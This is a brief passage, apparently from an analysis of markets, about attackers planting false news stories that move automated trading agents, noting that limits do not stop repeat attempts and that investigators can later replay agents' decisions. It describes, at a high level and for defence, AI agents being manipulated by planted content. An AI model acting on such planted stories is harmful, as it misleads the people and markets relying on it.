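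Limits also don't stop an attacker from trying again with a new story. Finding the attacker can take days, but investigators have time to wait for denials, compare outlets and replay agents' decisions, which would be impractical in the few minutes while the price is falling.
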